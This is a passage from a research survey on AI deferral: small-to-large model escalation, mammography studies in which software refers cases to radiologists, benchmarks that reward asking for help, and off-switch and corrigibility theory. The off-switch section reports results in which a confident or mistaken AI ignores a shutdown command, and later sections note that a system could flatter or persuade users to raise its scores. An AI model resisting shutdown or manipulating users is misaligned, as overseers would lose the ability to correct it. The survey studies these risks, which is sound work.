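An agent can also ask another model for help. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a form of deferral, called Bayesian self-escalation, in which a small model permanently hands the task to a larger one. Like the method of Davidov and colleagues for abandoning a solution midway, the system keeps estimating the chance that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how evenly the small model's probability is spread over possible next words.

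Let p be that estimate and q the larger model's chance of success. Handing over costs c, and letting the small model finish costs k in computation, both measured as fractions of the cost of a wrong answer. A simple rule is to hand over when

q − c + k > p.

This is the rule from learning to defer, with k added because handing over early saves the rest of the small model's work. In Shaikh's simulation, q was 0.90 and c was 0.15, so the threshold was 0.75 at the end of the answer, when k is zero. After the first word or word piece, k raised the threshold to 0.83. The small model was right 60% of the time on average, so the rule handed over 62% of tasks almost immediately, before the system had much information about them.

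A better rule accounts for the value of waiting for more evidence. Shaikh calculates this value by working backwards from the last step, comparing the loss from handing over now with the expected loss from continuing. In the simulation, this rule handed over 40% of tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy, while the simple rule handed over 68% and reached 93.4%. Both results are optimistic because the simulated large model was equally good at easy and hard tasks.

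The method fails when the small model is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30% of the small model's failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over fewer tasks, although it needed more help.

He then tested a version with a fixed threshold on 257 programming tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. The combined system solved 74.7%. It handed 37% of tasks to the large model, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. It generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model working alone, because it abandoned many failing attempts early. But this comparison counts tokens from both models equally, although the large model needs several times as much computation per token.

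The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed. But a larger model would not help with a HiL-Bench gap, where the missing information is not in the files. It might write better code for deleting the customer records, but it would still have to ask which of the three dates the company meant.

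## Clinical and laboratory studies of handing cases to people

Testing doctors on referred cases takes time and money, so most studies of deferral to people reuse decisions that doctors made without any software.

Most of the clinical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If either finds something suspicious, colleagues discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In Germany and Norway, screening finds cancer in about 6 women in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader finds, and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader correctly clears.

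### Simulations built from past readings

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system in which software gives each mammogram a suspicion score. The software clears scans below a lower threshold as normal, flags scans above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. The researchers calculated the system's accuracy from the software's decisions on the scans it cleared or flagged and the radiologist's recorded decisions on the rest.

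The table shows results for two German screening sites whose scans were not used to train the software. The last two rows use different thresholds.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Normal scans cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | 0% |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Software, referring uncertain scans | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Same, clearing more and flagging fewer | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
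| Same, clearing fewer and flagging more | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

With the main thresholds, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than a single radiologist's, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. The software performed worse than a radiologist overall, but better on the scans where its confidence was high.

The data included only cancers that screening had found. A radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% is therefore a share of the cancers that at least one of two readers detected, and it leaves out cancers that both missed. Vara, which developed the software, funded the study.

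*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on the clinician. It works with a diagnostic model that a hospital has bought and cannot modify, and uses only that model's confidence score. CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinician are right at each score, based on past cases with known diagnoses. It then defers to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician does better, given a chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity. The British data used to fit this rule contained only 243 cancers. With so few, many different cut-offs can fit equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates to avoid fitting chance patterns.

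In records of 25,856 British women, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, found as many cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. This version sent deferred scans to the usual two readers.

Dvijotham and colleagues also describe CoDoC as more accurate than double reading when it defers to one radiologist, who would read about 15% of scans. This claim is less convincing because CoDoC's specificity was slightly higher (96.5% compared with 96.1%) but its sensitivity was lower (64.4% compared with 67.6%), so it missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers.

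They also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, with five commercial diagnostic models. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them. They showed that no deferral rule based on the other two models' confidence scores could have helped much, because those scores didn't identify the cases where the clinician was better.

Both simulations assume that people judge referred cases exactly as they would have without AI, as does most training with the system loss. In the German simulation, radiologists still decide about 35% of normal scans. If knowing that the software was unsure lowered their specificity on those scans by 3 points, the system's 1-point gain would disappear.

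### Telling people that the model has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption on photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Wind and heat often trigger these cameras, so someone has to sort the empty photographs from those with animals. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's guess was right on half.

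Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. The table shows the participants' accuracy. The figures in the right-hand column are approximate because they come from the paper's combined averages.

| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
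| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling participants that the model had deferred improved their accuracy, and showing them its guess reduced it. Showing the guess without mentioning deferral raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Right guesses had less room to help because participants tended to agree with them even without seeing them. Participants also followed the model more when they were less sure of their own answer.

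Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder once they knew a photograph was difficult, but did not record how long participants took. The condition without a message also differed from working without AI, because participants had already practised with the model and saw these photographs mixed in with others that had a message. Some may have taken the lack of a message to mean that the model was confident. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to announce a deferral than about whether people behave as they would alone.

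It also shows that an expert's average accuracy can greatly overstate their accuracy on the cases a model gets wrong. In the project's past records, individual volunteers were about 96% accurate across all photographs. On the deferred photographs that the model got wrong, participants were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. The same photographs were hard for both the people and the model, so handing them over gained little.

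### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

A patient can need several decisions at once, and a system may defer on only some of them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions, based on 45 real cases, of patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none. The clinicians chose whether to give the standard treatment for each condition (antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, respectively).

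Jabbour and colleagues had each clinician treat three patients without AI, then six with it. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a prediction for every condition. The other 134 saw only some of the predictions, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. Before starting, this group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

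The table covers only the conditions where the model's prediction was wrong or was one of the few correct ones that the system also hid.

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

A simulation that assumed unchanged human performance would have predicted the same results in the last row as in the first. Unneeded treatments returned to their earlier level, but clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, compared with 31% without AI. That increase was statistically significant, but the remaining gap in overall accuracy was not. Jabbour and colleagues note that missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one in this condition, so the accuracy figures may make deferral look safer than it was.

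Despite the check, some clinicians may have taken the model's abstention as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. Either could explain why clinicians withheld treatment.

Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Their system hid every wrong prediction and some right ones, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real system would have to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would still show some confident mistakes. The recovery from 50% to 55% is therefore probably close to the best that hiding predictions could achieve with these clinicians and this message.

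The cases without AI always came first, and no group worked without AI throughout, so tiredness or practice could explain part of the difference.

Experience with decision support tools may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one before, hiding the predictions fully restored accuracy. Their rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for the 181 clinicians who had not used one. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test these differences formally.

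In both experiments, showing people wrong predictions made them less accurate. The deferral message helped people looking for animals in the Serengeti experiment, but in the clinical study it was followed by more missed treatments. The Serengeti model had only one answer to give or withhold, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some conditions beside a blank for another, which gave them more to misread.

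### The German rollout

The German programme later used Vara's commercial software in routine screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites by 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. This study, known as PRAIM, used the same two thresholds as the simulation, but the software made no decisions on its own. Two radiologists read every scan, including the 56.7% that the software tagged "normal".

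For the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, the software displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area only after a radiologist had called the scan normal. The simulation treated every warning as accepted, but in practice radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 they saw (48%). The accepted warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Some of the rejected warnings may also have marked real cancers, but only later follow-up can show this.

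Eisemann and colleagues reported that screening with the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. Recall rates did not differ significantly, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

These results depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each scan, and some read the scans tagged "normal" with it, then switched to another program for the rest. As a result, the comparison group had a larger share of suspicious scans. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, an increase of about 8%. The recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with the software and 38.4 without it. The adjustment balanced the groups by which radiologists read the scans and whether the software had tagged them. Several checks supported it, including an analysis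 of a sham intervention that correctly found almost no effect. An unmeasured difference between the groups could still change the results.

### The Swedish randomised trial

Random assignment avoids this problem. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main outcome. The software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The score determined whether one radiologist or two would read the scan, which was the only decision the software made alone.

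With the software, sensitivity was 80.5%, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a scan that led to no cancer diagnosis. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This is 12% lower with the software, but the uncertainty range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but it does not establish that the software reduces interval cancers.

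Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, that the trial reduced screen-reading workload by 44%. Each scan normally gets two readings, so we would expect this reduction if about 88% of scans had only one.

The trial is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it can't separate the effect of reading fewer scans twice from the effect of marking suspicious areas. The marks may have helped a single radiologist find cancers that would otherwise have needed a second reader.

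### Scans that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues used their data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. In the software group, radiologists who read the 154,891 tagged scans recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about one cancer for every 95 women recalled.

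The software may have missed more than 20 cancers, because knowing about the tag may have made radiologists less likely to see one. Among scans that the software judged normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the software group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the comparison group. However, they recalled slightly more of these women in the software group (1.2% compared with 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they were approving the scans without looking. With only 20 and 25 cancers in the two groups, chance or the radiologists' choice of software could also explain the difference in detection rates.

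The Spanish AITIC trial directly tested letting AI clear mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the AI strategy cleared about two thirds of scans this way. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by nearly as much.

In AITIC, however, radiologists still read the scans that the software would have cleared. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the trial evaluated the scans of all 31,301 women under both the AI strategy and standard double reading. This allowed both methods to be compared on the same women.

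The table shows how much each study let the software do.

| Study | What the software decided alone | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues | In simulation, cleared 63% of normal scans and flagged the most suspicious | The remaining scans, according to past records |
| PRAIM, Germany | Nothing | Every scan, by two radiologists |
| MASAI, Sweden | Whether a scan got a second reading | Every scan, by one or two radiologists |
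| AITIC, Spain | In the strategy being tested, cleared about two thirds of scans | Every scan, because standard double reading continued |

None of these studies therefore shows what happens to women when radiologists stop reading the scans that the software clears. Clinical guidance doesn't yet recommend this. Schiaffino and colleagues advise treating the software as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule.

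### How much time deferral saves

Eisemann and colleagues estimated that leaving the tagged scans unread would reduce workload by 56.7%, which is the share of scans with the tag. But these scans take less time to read. In the software group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged scans and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, leaving the tagged scans unread would save about 43% of the reading time. This figure may be too high or too low for another programme, because the tag itself probably made radiologists read faster.

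Bondi and colleagues' estimate has a similar problem. They calculate that deferring 1% of photographs would reduce human review from 302 hours a month to about 3. They get 302 hours by allowing 10 seconds for every photograph, although they say that easy ones take about 1 second. If the easy ones took 1 second each, reviewing every photograph would take about 33 hours a month. Deferral would still save about 90% of that time, or 30 hours a month instead of 299.

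Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated how much time Norway's breast screening programme could save by replacing one of the two readers of each scan with software. The programme screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Assuming one minute per reading, this took the equivalent of 6.5 full-time positions, out of 70.7 at the breast centres. Replacing one reader would halve the time spent on screen reading, from 9% of the radiologists' total work to 4.5%.

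More recalls could cancel the saving, since each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than the software saved. By their figures, the break-even recall rate is about 4.9%. The smaller increase in AITIC would leave a clear saving. In Norway, 15% more recalls would add about 0.9 years of work, while avoiding two thirds of readings would save up to 4.4 years. The true saving would be somewhat smaller, because the cleared scans are probably the quickest to read.

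### A workload of only hard cases

Deferral also changes which cases people see. In the German study, the median reading time was 16 seconds for a scan tagged "normal", 30 seconds for one without a confident prediction, and 99 seconds for one the software classified as highly suspicious. A radiologist who received only the untagged scans would have fewer to read, but would spend longer on each and have fewer easy ones in between. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI).

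Removing normal scans could make the people who read the rest more alert. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 evidence review, argues that reading mostly normal images may increase the risk of missing an abnormality. If software cleared two thirds of mammograms and almost none of those contained cancer, the cancer rate among the mammograms left for radiologists would rise from about 6 to about 18 per 1,000.

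This benefit depends on what else the software removes. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the software also took the most suspicious scans, so radiologists would lose the obvious cancers as well as the obviously normal scans. The scans it referred to them would be harder to read but had about the same rate of cancer as the whole population.

None of these studies compared the same people on a normal mixture of cases and on hard cases alone. The Serengeti experiment comes closest, since the model had deferred on all 80 photographs, but no comparison group saw a normal mixture. The experiment also took only 20 to 30 minutes, too short to show how people cope with such work over months.

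There is even less evidence about how the software affects radiologists' skill. The German and Swedish studies report outcomes for the women screened, but not how well radiologists read without the software after using it for a year or two. Excluding two thirds of scans would reduce the practice that the 95 radiologists in the Norwegian programme get, from an average of about 5,200 readings a year to about 1,700. They might lose some of their sense of what normal variation looks like, which they need for judging the doubtful scans. A programme could test this by occasionally giving radiologists a standard set of scans to read without the software.

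### What each kind of study can establish

Simulation makes it easy to compare thresholds before anyone uses the system. Leibig and colleagues tested 16 pairs of thresholds on the same scans, which would be impractical in a clinic. But a simulation based on past readings can't show how people respond to the software, and it may not predict how the software performs at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a 2026 study of Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. In past scans, replacing the second reader with the software appeared to increase detection by 17.7% and save 32% of reading time. When the researchers then ran the software on new scans at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate its threshold.

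Experiments with invented workflows, such as those by Bondi et al. and Jabbour et al., can isolate the effect of a single message because researchers control everything else. They give good evidence that the message matters, but poor estimates of how much it would matter in a hospital. A clinician answering an online survey for a gift card has less at stake than one treating a patient, and may not try as hard to work out what a deferral means.

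A rollout such as PRAIM shows what radiologists do with software in practice, including things nobody planned for. The researchers discovered only during the study that radiologists were switching programs according to the tag. This made the software's effect harder to measure, but it also revealed that some radiologists switched because its viewer lacked features that helped them examine suspicious scans.

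The studies' results differ most on false alarms. The German simulation predicted fewer, and PRAIM found no clear change in recalls after adjustment. In the Swedish trial, specificity was the same in both groups, while AITIC had nearly 15% more recalls. The systems used different software, thresholds and reading rules, so these results don't necessarily conflict, but a hospital can't assume that the specificity gain in a simulation will appear in its own programme.

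The Swedish trial gives the best evidence on patient outcomes, but it tested a different arrangement from the one in the simulations. A trial of full deferral would randomly assign scans cleared by software to either a radiologist or no further reading. It would have to be very large because, at the rate in the German software group, radiologists would find only about 13 cancers in 100,000 cleared scans.

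## Whether rewarding deferral leads to assistance or to more automation

A hospital decides how much its software may do on its own, but it can choose only from the systems that developers build. Some researchers argue that benchmarks encourage developers to build systems that replace people, and that different benchmarks could encourage them to build ones that assist people.

### The case for steering development

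Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object to the usual practice in AI research of calling a problem solved when a system working alone beats a person working alone. They draw on economic research that contrasts technologies that complement workers, which tend to raise productivity and create new tasks, with those that replace them, which can depress wages. Incentives, including leaderboards in Kulveit and colleagues' view, influence which kind developers build. They say current benchmarks mostly reward confident answers and neglect skills a good collaborator needs, such as asking questions and expressing uncertainty. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, similarly want more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together.

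Trinh and colleagues apply the argument to agents. On most agent benchmarks, an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that would have asked about it. They expect people to stay involved however capable agents become, because some of what an agent needs to know exists only in people's heads.

The case for rewarding deferral therefore depends on three claims: that developers optimise what benchmarks score, that training can improve deferral, and that a system that defers well keeps people involved in decisions. Hallucination rates fell after AA-Omniscience appeared, which is some evidence for the first claim, although the fall could have other causes. On the second claim, training with a reward based on Ask-F1 made a 32-billion-parameter model ask better questions.

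The claim that deferral keeps people in the decision is weaker. A person decides only the cases the model passes on, and the model decides the rest alone. How many it passes on depends on how good the model is.

### How the deferral rate falls as models improve

Suppose an expert is right on 90% of cases of every kind. The model knows its own chance of being right on each case, and this chance is spread evenly between a and 1. Under the optimal rule, the model defers when the expert's chance of being right, minus the consultation cost c, is higher than its own. The share of cases it defers is then

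(0.9 − c − a)/(1 − a),

or zero if that is negative.

| Model's chance of being right | Model's average accuracy | Deferred at c = 0 | Deferred at c = 0.05 | System accuracy at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 75% | 80% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90% | 50% | 25% | 92.5% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

All three models defer perfectly, and a metric based on the system loss would give each of them full credit for deferral. Yet the expert's share of the cases falls from 80% to zero across the three models. Raising c, the penalty for using the expert's time, has the same effect, and at c = 0.10 even the middle model would defer no cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes the deferral model as learning to choose the decision-maker with the best expected performance, and that objective places no value on human involvement itself.

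The calculation assumes that the expert is equally good on all cases. If the expert had extra information on a tenth of them, such as the patient's history, and was right on 99% of those, the best model in the table would still defer 90% of that tenth, or 9% of all cases. Trinh and colleagues have this situation in mind. The expert keeps this advantage only while the model lacks the information, and a hospital could give the model the patient's history too.

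The expert's skill could also change. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out that learning to defer treats the human as a decision-maker who does not learn. If seeing fewer cases lowered the expert's accuracy from 90% to 85%, the middle model would defer 25% of cases instead of 50% at c = 0, and the expert would get even less practice. Nobody has shown that this happens to radiologists, but the system loss gives a developer no reason to prevent it.

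A reward for deferral is meant to improve a model's estimates of when it is likely to be wrong. Better estimates can lower or raise the deferral rate even if accuracy stays the same. A model that is right 75% of the time but cannot identify its doubtful answers should defer every case to the expert, who is right 90% of the time. If it can later separate the half of cases it always gets right from the half it gets right 50% of the time, it should defer only the second half. A model that is right 95% of the time but cannot identify its doubtful answers should defer nothing. If it can later identify a quarter of cases on which its accuracy is 80%, and it is always right on the others, it should defer that quarter.

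Better estimates of when a model will be wrong therefore shift cases to the model if it is less accurate than the expert overall, and to the expert if it is more accurate. The German screening software was less accurate than a radiologist overall, so better estimates would shift cases to the software.

### Whether good abstention widens automation or limits it

Suppose a hospital will leave cases to software only if at most 5% of the software's decisions are wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time, and whose confidence is no guide to which answers are right, fails this test, so a person has to decide every case. The middle model in the table is also right 90% of the time, but it is right 95% of the time on the half of cases where it is most confident. The hospital could leave that half to the model without supervision. Since the two models are equally accurate overall, only the ability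 to abstain makes automation acceptable here.

The same argument applies to agents. A company is more likely to leave an agent working overnight if it trusts the agent to stop when it is unsure of a step. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval more often than new users do, but this may be because they have learned which tasks suit it.

Supporters of abstention can reply that it also confines automation to cases where errors are rare. If the hospital had been about to automate every case to save money, it would have had 10 wrong decisions per 100 cases. With the middle model deferring half the cases to the expert, it would have 7.5, including 2.5 made by the software. This protection depends on how well the confidence scores identify the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

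Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on what would happen without abstention. People already read every mammogram, so a model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong can mainly reduce the number they read. A general chatbot usually answers with nobody checking, so more abstention can only send some users elsewhere for an answer. Scoring abstention on factual questions could therefore make chatbots more cautious, while the same skill makes screening more automated.

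### Deference in the off-switch game

AI safety theorists met a similar problem when they asked whether a machine would let people turn it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

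Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The table shows the expected value of acting at once and of waiting, for different levels of confidence that the person would want the action.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, if the person never errs | Wait, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
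| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the person never errs, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. But the advantage of waiting shrinks from 3 points to 0.1 as the robot becomes more confident, and disappears when the robot is certain. If the person sometimes errs, a confident robot does better by ignoring the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

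When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should wait exactly when the person is more likely than it is to judge correctly. This is the deferral rule with no penalty for consulting the person, and under both, people lose their role once the machine becomes the better judge. A designer can't solve this by making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, much as over-abstention does.

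*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found more situations in which the robot should not defer, by letting each side have private information. In the main example, an assistant has code for deleting files, written for either the old or the new version of the operating system. The assistant can see which version the code is for, but only the user knows which version is on the computer. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, while the opposite mistake does little harm. The best plan for both is for the assistant to run old code immediately and ask only about new code. This plan has an expected value of 1.75, compared with 1 if the assistant always asks.

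Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer. In some of their examples, giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less rather than more. More information never makes the expected outcome worse, so this is not a problem by the theory's standard, though someone who values human control for other reasons would disagree.

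All of these results assume that the robot's goal is the person's good. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that a robot with a mistaken model of what people value may ignore a shutdown command and cause large losses. This failure is similar to a model's confident wrong answer, which no confidence threshold catches.

Other researchers have looked for deference that does not depend on uncertainty, so that an AI system would accept correction even when it was sure it was right. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI system pursuing it accepts updates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a longer time and a shorter one, and so has no reason to resist shutdown.

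### Knowing the answer and having the authority to decide

A model can have high confidence in an answer and still lack the authority to act on it. Suppose a hospital's software predicts with 97% accuracy whether a patient will agree to an operation. The surgeon must still ask the patient, because the decision belongs to the patient. Similarly, once the coding agent that deletes old customer records has learned which date counts, it can identify the records to delete, but the company may still require a manager to approve any deletion.

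Selective risk, error penalties and the system loss all measure whether an answer is right. They reward abstaining or deferring only when the answer is likely to be wrong, so a model should do either less often as it becomes more accurate. That is reasonable when the model lacks knowledge, but an agent's accuracy does not affect whether it needs the manager's approval.

HiL-Bench could discourage an agent from asking permission, because all its planted gaps concern information. An agent that asked "May I delete these records?" would usually get the reply "irrelevant question" and a lower precision score. A model trained heavily on the Ask-F1 reward might learn to ask for facts and stop asking for approval, although nobody has tested this.

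Ravikumar proposes leaving policy refusals out of capability scores because including them would make the scores hard to interpret. Needing approval is different from both refusal and abstention, since a company may allow a deletion and the agent may know how to do it, but someone else has to agree first. A benchmark could score cases that need approval separately.

We could instead try to put authority into the deferral rule as a bonus, v, for letting a person decide. The model would then defer when

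q − c + v > p,

where q and p are the person's and the model's chances of being right. With a 90% expert and a consultation cost of 0.05, a bonus above 0.15 would make the model defer every case, however accurate it became. But if the expert's accuracy fell to 80%, the bonus would have to be above 0.25. A patient's right to refuse an operation should not depend on how well the patient predicts the outcome, so a fixed rule suits such decisions better than a price.

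### Scoring the person and the system together

Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with software development. They would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source projects: a volunteer alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. The researchers would measure the results, the time taken, how often volunteers accepted wrong suggestions, and how well volunteers worked without AI before and after. This last measurement would track changes in the person's abilities, which the system loss doesn't measure.

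*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this with 45 experienced programmers and five language models. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. The improvement over the programmers alone is good evidence that the models helped on these tasks. The models' own score is much less informative, because *CentaurEval* kept only tasks that models almost always failed. It rejected any task template if a standard commercial model solved more than 5% of its instances, or if any of several leading models solved more than 10%. As models improve, fewer tasks will pass this filter.

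A team score does not by itself protect the person's role. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person 90%, a person who accepts every suggestion gives the team a score of 95%, and most attempts to intervene would lower that score. A benchmark could score the team's gain over the better of the two working alone, but a developer could raise that gain by making the system perform badly without a person. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure users' satisfaction and sense of control, but a flattering system could increase both without helping the users.

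Human participants are expensive, so researchers are also testing substitutes. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker language model as the worker in place of a human. On seven work tasks, each model being tested either produced the result itself or wrote advice for the worker. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the worker did better with no advice than with advice from any model.

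These results support Kulveit and colleagues' view that tests of solo performance are a poor way to choose an assistant. But other language models judged the work, and a weak model may use advice very differently from a person. An adviser could also do well by writing the finished work for the worker to copy, which would be automation rather than assistance. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated people probably lack much of the fatigue and bias of real ones, and want to use them only for early screening. Evaluations with real people are still rare. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where both Haupt and Brynjolfsson work, lists its own centaur evaluations as in preparation.

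### Crediting what the handover tells the person

When a model defers in the usual way, the expert gets no help with the case. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) propose that the machine instead give written guidance on every case and leave every decision to the expert. They report promising early results on a medical diagnosis task.

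*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when a system should show a person a model's prediction. The prediction's value is the person's chance of error without it minus their chance of error with it. If seeing the prediction would cut a person's chance of error on a case from 20% to 12%, its value is 0.08. If it would raise that chance from 10% to 15%, its value is −0.05, and the system should hide it. When the system can show only a limited number of predictions, it should show those with the highest positive values.

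The model's confidence is a poor guide to the value of showing a person its prediction, because confidence reflects how hard the case is for the model, while the value depends on how much the person would gain. In a test that used decisions people had already made about whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, accuracy was about 79% when people saw no predictions and 76% when they saw all of them. Showing predictions only where the model was least confident never beat showing none. Choosing which predictions to show by their estimated value raised accuracy to about 81%.

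Giacchetta and colleagues then ran experiments in which 545 people classified either emails or noisy photographs. Some participants chose when to see the model's advice, and a trained policy chose for the others. The table shows accuracy. The researchers calculated the last row afterwards by replacing the person's answer with the model's advice wherever the policy had shown that advice.

| Who chose when to show advice | Emails | Photographs |
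|---|---|---|
| The participant | 83% | 77% |
| The policy | 82% | 80% |
| The policy, with the advice replacing the person's answer | 85% | 82% |

The policy did significantly better than the participants' own choices on the photographs but not on the emails. One reason may be that people trusted advice less when they had not asked for it. On the emails the policy had selected, participants followed the advice 85% of the time when it appeared automatically and 96% of the time when they had requested it.

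The last row matters most for the choice between assistance and automation. The person made every decision in this experiment, but the results on the emails would have been significantly better if the model's advice had overruled the person's decisions. The difference on the photographs was just short of significance. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have reason to remove the person from those cases, even in a system designed to keep people in charge.

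Crediting the handover would also reward persuasion. If advice is usually right, a system can improve the person's accuracy by presenting it so forcefully that they don't question it. A fairer test would include cases where the advice is wrong and give credit when the person notices. It could also reward handovers that point to evidence, such as a suspicious web address in an email, without giving the verdict.

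### Fixing which decisions belong to people

Hospitals already set such rules. In the German screening programme two radiologists read every scan, and in the Swedish trial at least one did. Under these rules, a better model could change how radiologists spent their time, but every case would still involve a radiologist.

Fixed rules can add errors when the model is more accurate than the expert. In the earlier calculation, the best model was right 95% of the time and the expert 90%, so having the expert decide every case alone would add 5 errors per 100. Letting the expert see the model's answer could prevent some of these errors, but the expert may then start accepting whatever the model says. An organisation can formally follow the rule while its staff approve hundreds of decisions an hour. It could check for this by measuring how long staff spend on each case and whether they catch deliberately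 inserted errors.

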